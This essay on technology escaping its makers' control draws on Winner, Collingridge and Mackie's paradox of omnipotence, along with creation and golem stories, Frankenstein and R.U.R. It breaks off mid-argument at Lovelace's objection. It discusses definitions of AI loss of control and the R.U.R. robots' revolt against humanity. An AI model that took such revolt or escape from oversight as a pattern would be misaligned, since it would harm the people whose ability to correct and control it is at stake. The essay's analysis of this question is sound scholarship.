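# Technology That Escapes Its Makers' Control, and the Comparison with Creation

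## What it means to say that technology is out of control

Autonomous technology is the belief that technology has escaped human control and now follows its own course. Novelists, scientists and political theorists have voiced versions of this belief since the early nineteenth century, and many of them compare human inventors with a god whose creatures disobey. Critics reply that machines have owners, and that calling technology runaway obscures who runs it. The subject belongs mainly to the philosophy of technology, though theology and social theory also cover it, and engineers and legislators have recently taken it up in disputes over artificial intelligence.

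In *Autonomous Technology*, the American political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) made the title phrase a general label for any view on which technology is "somehow out of control by human agency". He adapted it from the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, who wrote of autonomous "technique". Winner admitted that the idea is, at least on the surface, "patently bizarre", since people design machines, pay for them and switch them on. He was puzzled that so many sober writers held it anyway. Werner Heisenberg, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, thought that the spread of technical civilisation had passed beyond human control, and suggested regarding it as a biological process. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith warned Americans that they were becoming servants of the machine they had built to serve them. The biologist René Dubos wrote that technology cannot escape human control in theory,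 but that in practice it goes its own way. Because so many level-headed people said something so odd, Winner took their statements as a sign that some ordinary belief about technology had probably stopped working for them.

### Three ordinary beliefs

He named three candidates: that people know best what they themselves have made, that they firmly control what they make, and that technology is neutral, a means whose benefit or harm depends on how people use it.

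Winner doubts that people know what they have made. His evidence is that technical knowledge has split into narrow specialties, so any one person understands very little of the machinery he or she depends on. Most people cannot repair what they own, and the expert who can repair it does not understand the neighboring field. This complaint is about how knowledge is spread through a society, and it could be true even if every part had an engineer who understood it perfectly well.

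For Winner, doubting that people control what they make means taking seriously a set of common reports: weapons programmes and road networks that seem to grow by their own momentum, inventions with consequences that nobody intended, and technical systems that respond only to their own internal requirements. He compares technology that is out of control to a slave who will not obey. Winner presents these reports as descriptions of how things appear, and a highway department may still be directing a road network that seems to grow by itself.

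The instrumental view holds that a technology is a neutral tool whose good or harm depends only on its users. The philosopher Andrew Feenberg (2003), in *What Is Philosophy of Technology?*, gives the American slogan "Guns don't kill people, people kill people" as a crude example, and remarks that most people hold the view without having thought about it. Martin Heidegger, in *The Question Concerning Technology*, conceded that the view is correct, even for a power plant or a jet aircraft, but denied that it captures what is essential about technology. He also noticed that people who think of technology as a means grow more anxious to master it the more it seems to slip from their control. Winner objects that technologies favour some ends and crowd out others, and that nobody would call the machinery of the industrial age neutral towards the highest ideals of medieval society.

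Winner treats the loss of neutrality as part of a general loss of mastery, but Feenberg argues in his lecture that neutrality and control are separate questions. He sorts theories of technology by whether they consider it neutral or value-laden and by whether they think humans can control it, and he finds defenders of all four combinations. Many theorists of modernisation, for example, thought technology was a neutral means of meeting human needs but that nobody could redirect its advance. Feenberg himself thinks that technology carries values and that people can control it. Guns are not neutral, because a country full of them is a different social world from a disarmed one, but a legislature can still choose between the two. Showing that a technology shapes its users' lives is therefore not enough to show that it is beyond human control.

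Feenberg also warns against misreading "autonomous", which in Kant's ethics describes a will that gives itself its own law. Calling technology autonomous does not mean that it makes itself. Everyone in this debate accepts that people invent technology, and the dispute is over whether they are free to decide what comes next.

### Four claims in one phrase

Even with neutrality out of the way, people who say that technology is out of control may mean any of four things.

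- There is a device that its operator cannot stop. A car rolls down a hill after its brakes have failed.
- There is a large system that no participant steers. A traffic jam forms on a Friday evening, and none of the drivers in it chose it or can dissolve it.
- Nobody directs technological change as a whole. Over some years parking, banking and train tickets all come to depend on a smartphone, though no person or office ever decided that everyone must carry one.
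- There is a made agent that pursues its own ends. A sheepdog is about as near as daily life comes. People bred it and trained it, and when it leaves the flock to chase a rabbit it is doing something it wants to do.

None of these senses of "out of control" entails another. A runaway car has no aims, and it can be the only car on the road, in a country whose government licenses every new invention. In a traffic jam, every car's brakes work and no car has aims, and jams would still happen if a ministry planned all technical change. Every smartphone has an off switch and no aims, and engineers control the network that carries its calls, so the drift towards smartphones needs neither a runaway device nor an unsteered system. A dog has aims of its own, but it may still come when called, a single dog is not a large system, and breeders choose fairly carefully what the next generation of dogs will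 be like.

The four can cause one another. A traffic jam, for example, may keep a mechanic from reaching the car with bad brakes. But evidence for one is not evidence for the rest, and many writers on the subject switch between them without saying so. Heisenberg's remark is about technological change across whole civilisations, so it gives no reason to expect trouble with a particular reactor.

Winner's categories were somewhat different: a process of change that transforms the human world, large systems that seem to grow by themselves, and individuals dwarfed by an apparatus they need to survive. The made agent appears in his book mostly as a symbol. He argued that stories about machines with wills depict human powers that people have moved into their devices and no longer direct. An online essay, *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, shows how far this is from the fear of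 a hostile machine mind. It describes an army that adopts information technology to let its units act more freely, but ends up with generals giving orders to corporals by video link. Everyone involved acts willingly and no machine has a plan. The essay treats this as the bleaker possibility because there is no enemy to defeat. This possibility is also easier to establish, because it doesn't require showing that a machine can have goals.

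### What control consists of

Someone controls an outcome when they can take an action that would change it and they know enough to choose that action in time.

The definition is close to two conditions that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out in 1980. To avoid a technology's harms, people must know that it has or will have them, and must be able to change it (quoted in Marvin Croy's *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, 1996). Either condition can fail alone. The driver whose brakes have failed knows what is happening but can do nothing about it. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the operators lacked knowledge instead. A relief valve had stuck open, but they thought it was closed because the light on their panel showed the electrical command to the valve rather than its position. They could have stopped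 the leak with a second valve, but for more than two hours they did not know they needed to.

Collingridge thought that technologies are easy to change before people can foresee their effects, but hard to change once those effects are visible, a problem known as the dilemma of control. In 1908, engineers and governments could easily have changed the design and use of the motor car, but they could not have foreseen its effects on air quality or the trouble with lead in petrol. By the time anyone could see those effects, changing the car meant changing many other things that had grown up with it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, attributes the difficulty at this later stage to people rather than to the technology itself, because constituencies form around a technology and have an interest in its continuing.

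Croy thinks the dilemma is too neat because foresight comes in degrees. The consequences of an electric car in 1990 were far easier to forecast than those of the petrol car in 1908. He argues that most technologies fall somewhere between total ignorance and knowledge that arrives too late. He also doubts Collingridge's remedy, which was to prefer decisions whose mistakes people can discover and undo cheaply. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution, so nobody could have worked out which path would be cheap to correct. That seems right, but it is a stronger objection to the remedy than to the two conditions, which Croy does not refute.

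His reconstruction of the dilemma contains a distinction that matters more here. He says that early control is not possible, while late control is not *feasible*. A city whose residents complain that they cannot escape the car could close its streets to cars next month, but the residents will not accept what they would have to give up. Whether an action is "open" to people depends on how much one expects them to give up, and writers who call a technology unstoppable often don't say what people would have to give up to stop it.

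### Whose control, and by what right

A claim that control has been lost is incomplete unless it specifies who has lost it, because one party may be able to take an action that another cannot. "The maker" is too vague, because it could mean the inventor, the manufacturer, the state that pays for or licenses the technology, or humanity at large. An inventor who sells a patent loses control of the device to the firm that buys it. If every government commands its own missiles but none can end the arms race, then each state controls its weapons even though humanity, taken as a single maker, does not.

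In *Capital*, as Winner recounts, Karl Marx describes the factory as a mechanical monster with the workman as its living appendage, then immediately insists that the machinery has a master, the capitalist. The machine is outside the worker's control but under the owner's. Seymour Melman, a critic of American military spending, objected on similar grounds to the idea that a weapons system holds its makers captive. He wrote that men may be captives, "but only of other men". Winner conceded that such criticisms make a great deal of sense and that his approach left out much of political life. His example of Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, shows why the question of who has control matters. Speer offered unleashed technology as part of the explanation for the crimes of the Nazi regime. But he had run the armaments economy, so he had controlled a good part of whatever had escaped humanity's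 control by 1945, and Winner judged that the apology fails.

The safety organisation Apollo Research compared definitions of "loss of control" in recent writing on artificial intelligence (AI). It found that some authors mean the loss of reliable direction or oversight, while others mean a situation with no clear path to regaining control. A company that loses track of an AI system for an afternoon but can still shut it down has lost control in the first sense but not the second. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the 2026 report considers systems that operate outside of *anyone's* control. This is a much stronger condition than escaping the developer's control, since a stolen system that does everything the thief wants would not meet it.

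The phrase also assumes that technology ought to be under control. Winner points out that "out of control" interests people only when they expect control, which is why nobody says it of the tides. Not every culture has thought that it must control its surroundings to survive. He traces the Western expectation to writers such as Francis Bacon, who held that extending the human race's dominion over the universe was a nobler ambition than ruling other people. Winner adds that this tradition pictures dominion only as a master's power over a slave, with hardly any place for consent and participation, which are central to thinking about political power. The complaint therefore combines a statement of fact, that some party lacks the action or the information needed for control, with a claim that this party was entitled to both. One can accept the fact and dispute the entitlement. Genus and Stirling,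 in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, suggest that the notion of control may hinder Collingridge's aim as much as help it. He wanted a say for people whom incumbent interests usually shut out, and giving a ministry or manufacturer more control would not have achieved that.

The comparison with creation likens human makers to God or some other creator, and what they make to creatures. A creator is commonly supposed to have authority over a creature simply from having made it, so the creature's deviation counts as disobedience, whereas a user of tools would see a malfunction. Winner finds this pattern in Genesis and in the Greek tale of Prometheus, who shaped the human race from clay. In those stories human beings are the artefact that goes its own way. In later tales of living machines, including Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, they are the creators. The analogy suits a made agent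 with ends of its own. It suits the other cases badly, since a traffic jam has no creator and a car with failed brakes is not disobeying anyone.

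## Stories of made beings that turn on their makers

In the oldest of these stories, the made beings are humans. In Genesis, God forms a man from dust, puts him in a garden and forbids him to eat the fruit of one tree. The man and his wife eat it anyway, after a serpent tells them that it will make them like God. The serpent gives them a reason to disobey an order they understand and are able to disregard, so their disobedience involves no malfunction.

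The story of Adam and Eve shows that a creature can disobey a maker who stays in control of what happens next. God soon finds out that they have eaten the forbidden fruit, and he drives them from the garden before they can eat from a second tree and live for ever. Whether he foresaw or even intended their disobedience is a question for theologians. *The Golem in the age of artificial intelligence* (Vudka, 2020) describes Adam as a golem, the artificial man of Jewish legend, who rebelled against his creator. The comparison is a little loose, because the Talmud applies the word to Adam only for the hours before he had a soul, when he could not have disobeyed anyone.

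Prometheus is a different case because humans never turn on him. In Ovid's *Metamorphoses*, as Oancea notes in *Frankenstein or Pygmalion?* (2025), he makes human beings out of clay and water. In Hesiod's much older poems, he steals fire for them after Zeus withholds it. It is Zeus who loses control, when a fellow god gives fire away. Zeus chains Prometheus to a rock and sends humanity the first woman, Pandora, with her jar of evils, but he doesn't get the fire back.

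### The golem

The Hebrew word *golem* occurs once in the Bible, in Psalm 139, where the speaker says that God saw his *golem* before he was born. Ambrus (2020), in *The Golem Legend and the Enigma of Facebook*, describes two interpretations of the word, both of which refer to an incomplete human being. Gershom Scholem, the historian of Jewish mysticism, took it to mean something unformed, while Moshe Idel, a later historian of the subject, thinks it may well mean an embryo that already has a shape.

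The Talmud has a story about an artificial man, though it does not yet call him a golem. In the tractate Sanhedrin (65b), a rabbi named Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira. Zeira speaks to the man, gets no answer and concludes that a colleague made him. He then destroys the man with one sentence, "Return to your dust!", as translated in Posen Library's *The Righteous Create Beings* (2025). Just before the story, Rava remarks that the righteous could create a world if their sins did not separate them from God, and Ambrus infers that the man cannot speak because Rava is imperfect. Zevi Ashkenazi, an eighteenth-century authority on Jewish law, reasoned that Zeira cannot have committed murder, so the silent man cannot have been human.

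Jewish mystics in twelfth- and thirteenth-century Germany turned the making of a golem into a rite. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Golem*, they shaped a figure from virgin soil and walked round it reciting combinations of letters, and to undo the work they walked the other way and recited the letters in reverse. They did this for the ecstatic experience, not to put the golem to work. In some legends the makers bring the figure to life by writing *emet*, "truth", on its forehead, and stop it by erasing the first letter, which leaves *met*, "dead". In one early thirteenth-century text, a talking golem warns its makers that they risk taking God's place and recommends that they destroy it.

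Golems became dangerous in stories only after they became servants. Tales of golem servants appeared among German Jews in the fifteenth century. A Polish manuscript from the mid-seventeenth century credits Rabbi Eliyahu of Chelm, who died in 1583, with a golem that did hard work for him for a long time, and mentions no danger. The danger first appears in a letter by Christoph Arnold, a Christian poet, printed in 1674 according to *The Golem* (Gelbin, 2021). Arnold's golem does housework and may not leave the house. It grows a little every day, and the household must rub out the letter on its forehead before it gets too strong for them. Rabbi Elias, presumably Eliyahu, waits until he can no longer reach its forehead. He tells the golem to pull off his boots and erases the letter when it bends down. The golem turns back into clay, falls on him and crushes him.

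This golem never disobeys. It kills its master while carrying out an order, and the switch works as it should. But the switch is on the golem's forehead and the golem is growing, so each day of delay makes the switch harder to reach, and the rabbi has a good reason to delay because the golem is doing the housework. Other versions keep the set-up but change the timing or the damage. Jacob Emden, Ashkenazi's son, told one in which the golem only slaps its maker. In the Jewish Encyclopedia's version, the rabbi fears that the golem may destroy the world and removes the holy name from its forehead while he can still reach it.

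Most people today know the golem as the servant of Judah Loew, a rabbi of Prague who died in 1609. Control of the golem depends on Loew remembering to deactivate it every Friday evening so that it rests on the Sabbath. One Friday he forgets, and the golem goes on a rampage until he manages to stop it.

The historical Loew had nothing to do with the story. *Golem Revival* (Humanities, 2008) points out that no work by him, his contemporaries or his disciples mentions it. Scholem guessed that the legend passed from Eliyahu to Loew in the later eighteenth century, but Dekel and Gurley (2025), in *The Golem, the Ghost, and the Rose*, trace the earliest known version to a novel that Seligmann Kohn published in 1834. The golem who defends the Jews of Prague against accusations of ritual murder is also a modern invention. Much of his fame comes from a 1909 book by Yudl Rosenberg, a Warsaw rabbi who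 passed it off as the work of Loew's son-in-law. People who cite the golem as an ancient warning about technology are therefore wrong about its age. The golem as a dangerous servant dates from the seventeenth century, and by Dekel and Gurley's dating, the story of the runaway golem of Prague was first printed sixteen years after *Frankenstein*.

Ambrus nevertheless thinks the golem is the better image of present-day technology, because of the way it fails. Frankenstein's creature reasons, suffers and wants things, so he is revolting when he turns on his maker. The golem has no intentions, harmful or otherwise, and can only malfunction. Ambrus's example is Facebook, whose managers direct its algorithms but may still lose control of the system as a whole. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. An engineer can repair a malfunction or fit a better switch, whereas someone facing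 a rebel has to persuade him, give him what he wants or overpower him.

Ambrus thinks golems malfunction because of a tension between their human and subhuman sides. I don't find that explanation helpful here.

In Arnold's tale, the golem's size and weight explain everything that happens. The idea of a made being turning on its maker fits the Prague version better, where the golem is human enough for the Sabbath to apply to it and responds by mindlessly smashing things.

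### The apprentice's broom

In Johann Wolfgang von Goethe's poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* (1797), a magician's apprentice, left alone, tries one of his master's spells. He orders an old broom to fetch water for a bath. The broom runs to the river and back until the tub is full, then fills every bowl in the house and keeps going. The apprentice has forgotten the word that would turn it back into a broom, so he splits it with an axe, but both halves get up and fetch water. The house is flooding by the time the magician comes home and sends the brooms to their corner with a single command.

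According to Gelbin, Jewish authors first suggested in the 1840s that the golem inspired Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice". But the golem is hardly needed to explain the poem, because the Greek satirist Lucian had told nearly the same story in the second century, with a pestle instead of a broom.

The apprentice can see what is happening and knows what he wants, but he has no way to stop the broom. The magician has one, and the apprentice started the broom without making sure that he had it too.

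The apprentice's order was also faulty, since he never said how much water to fetch. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, collected tales with this fault in *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964). As Ambrus summarises them, people get literally what they asked for and wish that they had never asked. One of Wiener's examples is W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish on a magic paw for two hundred pounds. The money arrives as compensation for the death of their son, who was killed by machinery at his factory. The right word would have saved the apprentice at any moment before the flood, but it would not have helped the couple, because they learned how their wish would be granted only after it had come true. Ambrus adds that they could not easily have worded it better, because the list of unwanted results to rule out is endless.

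### Frankenstein

Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein; or, The Modern Prometheus* (1818) is about a maker who abandons his creation. Victor Frankenstein, a student at Ingolstadt, spends nearly two years building a man about eight feet tall from materials he collects in dissecting rooms and slaughterhouses. He has chosen the features for their beauty, but when the creature's eyes open he is so disgusted that he runs out of the room. Later that night he wakes to find the creature at his bedside, holding out a hand and trying to speak, and he runs away again. The next day he is overjoyed to find the creature gone. He tells nobody and does not look for it. Oancea observes that Victor recoils only after achieving the success he had hoped for.

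At first the creature harms no one. He hides in a hovel next to a cottage, learns to speak and read by watching the family through a crack in the wall, and secretly gathers their firewood. When he finally introduces himself to the blind father, the son comes in and beats him. He pulls a drowning girl out of a river, and the man with her shoots him. Near Geneva he comes across a small boy who turns out to be Victor's brother William, and strangles him. He then plants evidence on a servant, Justine Moritz, who is executed for the murder.

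Victor and the creature meet on a glacier in the Alps. The creature says that he ought to have been Victor's Adam. "I was benevolent and good; misery made me a fiend." He promises that if Victor makes him a companion of his own kind, the two of them will go to the wilds of South America and no human being will see them again. He threatens to ruin Victor if he refuses. Victor agrees and sets to work on an island in the Orkneys, but he begins to have doubts. The companion will be able to think for herself and will not have agreed to the bargain. She and the creature may hate each other, or they may have children. Victor tears her unfinished body to pieces while the creature watches at the window.

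The creature kills Victor's closest friend, and then his bride on their wedding night. Victor chases him to the Arctic and dies on a ship there. The creature grieves over the body, announces that he will burn himself on a pyre, and drifts off on the ice.

Critics dispute whether Victor's fault was the pride of making a man at all or his neglect of the man he had made. In either case, the plot gives him several chances to prevent harm. He could have stayed in the room on the first night, when the creature was as helpless as a baby, or he could have warned someone. When they meet on the glacier, he can no longer overpower the creature, but he can still negotiate. He thinks ahead only once, when he destroys the creature's companion. His reasoning is good, because she would be able to reason for herself and would not be bound by an agreement she never consented to. But he acts on this imagined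 danger while ignoring the one the creature has described to his face.

Most people know the Frankenstein story from films, especially James Whale's 1931 version. In that film, the scientist's assistant drops the healthy brain he was sent to steal and takes a criminal's brain instead, and the creature never learns to talk. This makes the disaster seem like the result of a faulty part, which a more careful assistant might have prevented. In the novel, the creature's brain is not defective, and he explains at length why he turned on his maker.

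### The Machine Stops

In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), humanity lives underground, each person alone in a small six-sided room where the Machine supplies air, food, music and conversation at the press of a button. Vashti, who lectures on music, hates to leave her room. Only her son Kuno rebels. He climbs to the surface without permission, and the Machine's repair apparatus drags him back. Some years later, gasping noises appear in the music, the bathwater begins to smell, and beds fail to appear when people call for them. People complain to a committee, then get used to each defect. The repair apparatus itself turns out to need repair. Finally the Machine stops, and the people underground die, including Vashti and Kuno.

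Forster gives two reasons why nobody could keep the Machine from stopping. The first is that each worker knew his own duties and less and less about his neighbour's, until no one "understood the monster as a whole". Winner complained of the same splitting of knowledge into specialties almost seventy years later. The second is that hardly anyone could live without the Machine. Kuno sees the end coming, but his foresight is of little use to people who cannot breathe comfortably on the surface. Arnold's rabbi and Goethe's apprentice desperately wanted their servants to stop, but in Forster's story the stopping is the disaster, so an off switch would only have brought it on sooner.

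### Robots who want no master

*R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (Čapek, 1923), the English version of a 1920 play, combines several of these failures. The play introduced the word "robot", which comes from the Czech for forced labour, as Jordan explains in *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'*. The robots are made of artificial flesh. Old Rossum, who discovered the substance, wanted to prove that God was unnecessary. Young Rossum, an engineer, wanted cheap workers, and left out every human trait that does not help with work. By the first act a robot costs 150 dollars, down from 10,000 fifteen years earlier, and replaces two and a half workmen. Now and then a robot throws down whatever it is holding and gnashes its teeth. The managers regard this as a mechanical fault and send the robot to the stamping mill.

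Ten years later, workers in America have rioted and smashed robots, people have armed the robots against the rioters, and governments have bought robots as soldiers. Women have stopped having children. Universities petition for limits on production, but the company's shareholders refuse, the governments want bigger armies, and manufacturers are ordering as many robots as they can get. Dr Gall, the head of the experimental department, says nobody has dared to demand a complete halt, because robots are so convenient that people would stone anyone who did.

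Meanwhile, Gall has secretly changed the formula for a few hundred robots to please Helena, the general manager's wife, who wants them to be more like people. One of them, Radius, smashes some statues and tells her that he wants to be master over people. The factory is under strict orders to destroy any robot that has such a fit. Helena saves him, though Gall warns her that this is dangerous, and Radius goes on to lead the revolt. The robots kill everyone except Alquist, a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands. They then find that the formula is lost and that they cannot make more robots.

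The wish to revolt comes from the altered robots, but there are only a few hundred of them, too few to conquer the world. They win because their makers have already sold millions of other robots and armed them. Every buyer had an ordinary reason to buy, so the sales required no conspiracy or mad scientist. Čapek seems to have cared about this part of the story at least as much as the uprising. He told a London paper that "the product of the human brain has escaped the control of human hands." Gelbin quotes another remark, that industry masters the people who think they master it, because robots are a war industry and someone must produce them.

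Jordan concludes that in both *Frankenstein* and *R.U.R.* people suffer for playing God. Playing God describes old Rossum's ambition well enough, but his artificial man lived for three days and hurt nobody. The robots who end the human race come from a business with no interest in God.

### What the stories can establish

A story can show that a kind of failure is possible in principle. Although golems don't exist, Arnold's tale is enough to establish that a servant can kill its master without disobeying him, and that an off switch can work perfectly and still be out of reach.

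Readers cannot learn from fiction how likely any of these failures is, because writers prefer plots in which something goes wrong. People have retold the story of the golem that crushed its owner for three and a half centuries, but the golem that worked for years without incident gets one line in a manuscript. Ovid's story of Pygmalion, a sculptor who marries his ivory statue after it comes to life, is a rare one in which the creation causes its maker no trouble. Vudka argues that stories about artificial intelligence influence how engineers build it and how governments regulate it. If so, the preference for stories of disaster could distort both the engineering and the regulation.

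Isaac Asimov, who began publishing robot stories in 1940, had a similar complaint. He coined the phrase "Frankenstein complex" for what Ambrus describes as the fear that technology can make humanity obsolete. Asimov was tired of plots in which a robot destroys its maker as punishment for creating it. He pointed out that knives have hilts and electric wires have insulation, and said engineers would surely design robots for safety too. This is a fair objection to anyone who expects machines to revolt because Shelley's creature did. But it isn't evidence that the safeguards would work, and in Asimov's own fiction they often go wrong. In "Runaround" (1942), a robot on Mercury has rules to obey orders and to protect itself. Someone casually orders it to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool. It circles the pool at the distance where the two rules balance, while the men who need the selenium run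 out of time.

The table's last column is a judgement about each plot, and some remedies would have been much harder to carry out than others.

| Story | What the maker makes | How control fails | What would have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis | The first humans, from dust | They understand an order and disobey it, though God can still expel them | A guard on the tree; God posts one only afterwards, to protect the other tree |
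| Prometheus | Humans, from clay | An insider gives them fire, and Zeus does not get it back | Keeping fire out of the insider's reach |
| Golem of Chelm | A clay servant that grows | The owner waits until he cannot reach the switch | Erasing the letter sooner, or a switch that works from a distance |
| Golem of Prague | A clay servant | The rabbi forgets the weekly shutdown | A shutdown that does not depend on one person's memory |
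| *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* | A broom that carries water | The user has no command to stop it | Learning the second spell before using the first, or ordering a fixed number of buckets |
| *Frankenstein* | A man who can reason | The maker abandons him, then breaks a promise to him | Care from the first night; perhaps keeping the promise |
| *The Machine Stops* | A system that keeps everyone alive | No one understands the whole, and hardly anyone can live without it | People who could repair it, or live on the surface |
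| *R.U.R.* | Artificial workers | Buyers multiply and arm them, and a scientist secretly alters a few | Limits on numbers and weapons, and a check on changes to the formula |

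## Whether a maker can make something it cannot control

In Genesis, God can still expel Adam and Eve after they disobey him. In *Evil and Omnipotence*, the Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie (1955) asked whether an all-powerful God could make creatures that he could not control afterwards. The question arose from the problem of evil, the difficulty of explaining why a good and all-powerful God allows evil. Many theologians answer that God gave people free will and that the evil is their doing. Mackie asked why God does not step in when he sees people beginning to choose badly. If God could step in but doesn't, then the freedom of even a wicked choice must make it so valuable that preventing it would be a loss. Theologians do not usually describe sin that way. Mackie concluded that the free-will answer works only if God has made people so free that he cannot control them.

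Can an omnipotent being make something it cannot control? Mackie called this the paradox of omnipotence, because either answer seems to imply that the being is not omnipotent.

- Suppose the answer is yes. Once God has made such a thing, there is something he cannot do, namely control it, so he is no longer omnipotent.
- Suppose the answer is no. Then there is already something he cannot do, namely make it, so he is not omnipotent to begin with.

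A more familiar version asks whether God could make a stone too heavy for him to lift. Mackie rejected the objection that both versions are nonsense, like asking whether God could draw a round square. He argued that it makes sense to say that a human mechanic has made a machine he cannot control. If the question becomes puzzling only when God takes the mechanic's place, the trouble must lie in the idea of omnipotence.

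### Determining, foreseeing and controlling

Mackie's example of the mechanic also shows that the puzzle does not depend on free will, because a machine without free will may well be beyond its maker's control.

Mackie is asking about subsequent control, the maker's power to change or stop what a thing does once it exists. A determinist, who believes that earlier causes fix everything that happens, might object that whoever makes a thing also determines how it will behave. On this view, the mechanic settled what the machine would do by choosing its materials and structure, even if he knew too little about them to predict it. God, who made and knows everything, both determines and foresees what his creatures do. Mackie grants all this but considers it irrelevant to his question.

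A person can determine, foresee or control something without doing all three. A gunner determines where a shell will land, and a good gunner also foresees it, but he can do nothing about it after firing. An astronomer foresees an eclipse that she neither determined nor controls. A woman walking a dog does not decide what it lunges at and often cannot predict it, but she can keep it off the road with a lead.

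Determinism does not give a gunner control over a shell in flight. If the shell's path follows strictly from the charge and the angle of the barrel, his earlier choices were decisive, but he would need a second cause that he could apply after firing to steer it, such as a fin that responds to a radio signal. The shell can obey the same deterministic laws with or without the fin.

A determinist could give a better reply. A maker who foresaw everything could do all his controlling in advance by choosing, out of all the things he might make, the one whose whole history he wanted. He would need to control it afterward only if he changed his mind. Human makers can also choose freely among designs, but they don't know what most of those designs will lead to, so they need control later to correct what they failed to foresee.

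### Two orders of power

Mackie solved his paradox by comparing God with a parliament. Could the British parliament pass a law that forbids any later parliament to nationalise the banks, and also forbids its own repeal? If it could, later parliaments would not be sovereign. If it could not, there would be a law it cannot make, so it would not be sovereign now.

His solution is to separate two kinds of authority. First-order sovereignty is unlimited authority to make laws for everyone other than the legislature, and second-order sovereignty is unlimited authority to make laws about the legislature's own powers. Today's parliament may have both. But if it has second-order sovereignty, it may use it to take away the first-order sovereignty of later parliaments, so nobody can guarantee that every later parliament will have first-order sovereignty.

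Mackie divides omnipotence in the same way. First-order omnipotence is unlimited power to act, and second-order omnipotence is unlimited power to decide what powers things shall have. If God always has first-order omnipotence, nothing else ever has the power to act independently of him. If God once used second-order omnipotence to give creatures independent powers, he has not had first-order omnipotence since. Mackie concludes that no being that continues through time can always be omnipotent in both senses. Placing God outside time would avoid the paradox, but the free-will answer to the problem of evil depends on the claim that God made people he could not *afterwards* control, which would be meaningless if God were outside time.

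### Replies to the paradox

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omnipotence* finds a gap in the usual form of the argument. Even if God can make a thing he could not control, it doesn't follow that there is anything he cannot do now. He would lose his omnipotence only by making the thing, so if he never makes it, he stays omnipotent for ever. The paradox is therefore a problem only for the traditional belief that God is omnipotent at every time and could not have been otherwise. A note in Mele and Smith's *The New Paradox of the Stone* (1988) describes how an omnipotent being might lose its omnipotence. It would first irretrievably give up the strength to lift more than a certain weight, and then make a heavier stone.

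In 1963 the American philosopher George Mavrodes argued that an omnipotent God cannot make something he cannot control. He followed Thomas Aquinas, who held that omnipotence does not include the power to do what is self-contradictory. If God is omnipotent, he can control anything, so "a thing God cannot control" is self-contradictory. His inability to make one is then no more a weakness than his inability to draw a round square.

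However, one can describe the same task without contradiction. "Making something that its maker cannot control" is a possible task, and on Mackie's account mechanics sometimes perform it. Wreen (2022), in *The Contradiction Approach to Solving Problems about Omnipotence*, credits the philosopher Alvin Plantinga with first noticing, in 1967, that alternative descriptions cause trouble for replies like Mavrodes's. In Wreen's own example, God happens to be the last person that someone called Wilfrid thought about. The words "a stone too heavy for the last person Wilfrid thought about" contain no contradiction, but God still cannot make that stone.

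Plantinga gives a counterexample to the definition of an omnipotent being as one that can do everything that is possible for *it* to do. He imagines a man called McEar, who by nature can only scratch his ear. McEar can do that, so the definition makes him omnipotent. Wreen repairs the definition several times and concludes that looking for contradictions solves more of these problems than its critics think, but cannot solve all of them.

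He still defends the main point of Mavrodes's reply. Churchill can make an object too heavy for its maker to lift and God cannot, but this does not count against God. That seems right, because Churchill can do it only because he has a weakness, namely that there are objects he cannot lift. Similarly, someone who can make an uncontrollable machine has the skill to build it but lacks the means to stop it.

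Plantinga has a separate answer for creatures with free will. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks it is logically impossible for anyone but Caesar to bring it about that Caesar *freely* decides not to cross the Rubicon. If God brought it about, Caesar's decision would not be free. So God can make people whose free choices he cannot dictate, and this does not diminish his power. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz held that an omnipotent being could bring about any possible world. Such a being could not even make creatures that it *does* not control, because in choosing a world it would also choose everything they decide. Plantinga called this view "Leibniz's Lapse". Mackie would not have accepted Plantinga's account of freedom, because he thought God could have made people who always freely choose what is good.

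Even if Plantinga is right, God keeps most of what people ordinarily mean by control. He could keep Caesar's army out of Italy in many ways, such as by flooding the Rubicon or laming Caesar's horse, but he cannot ensure that Caesar freely chooses to stay behind. A maker may therefore be unable to guarantee willing obedience, however powerful it is.

### Makers with limited power

The paradox does not arise for human makers, because nobody supposed that they were omnipotent. A mechanic can say that he is able to make a machine he cannot control, and there is no contradiction. So "I made it, so I can control it" is not a logical truth. Making a thing and stopping it take different powers, as when one match starts a forest fire that a whole fire brigade may be unable to put out. The claim may hold for most machines, but someone has to check it for each one.

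It also does not follow that makers usually or necessarily lose control. Makers have a modest counterpart to Mackie's second order of power when they design a machine, because they decide what it will be able to do and what they will be able to do to it later. They can fit a brake or seal the casing. Sometimes they give up control on purpose. Banks put time locks on their vaults so that nobody, including the manager, can open them before morning, because a robber could otherwise force the manager to.

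A maker can also lose control without becoming weaker. Mele and Smith read the puzzle of the stone as a contest between God at one time, who makes the stone, and God at a later time, who tries to lift it. The later one always wins, but only because he moves last. They then imagine Fred, an omnipotent being who wants company and creates Barney, who is also omnipotent. Fred feels as strong as ever, but he can no longer be sure of getting his way. If Fred tries to destroy a stone while Barney tries to preserve it, neither does what he intended, and whatever happens to the stone has no cause. Two such beings who disagreed about everything would accomplish less than an ordinary person. Human makers are unlikely to create an omnipotent being, but their control also depends on how their powers compare with those of the thing they make, and they can change that balance just by making something strong.

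### Lovelace's objection

Many people think that machines are a special case, because a machine has nothing in it except what people put there. The classic statement comes from Ada Lovelace, the English mathematician who published notes in 1843 on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose calculating machine that Charles Babbage had designed but never built. She wrote that the engine had no pretensions to originate anything and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". As an argument that machines cannot escape control, her remark would go like this:

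1. A machine does only what people have ordered it to do.
2. People can order only what they know how to specify.
3. So a machine does only what people knew how to specify, and originates nothing.
4. Anything that does only what people have specified remains under their control.
5. So machines remain under people's control.

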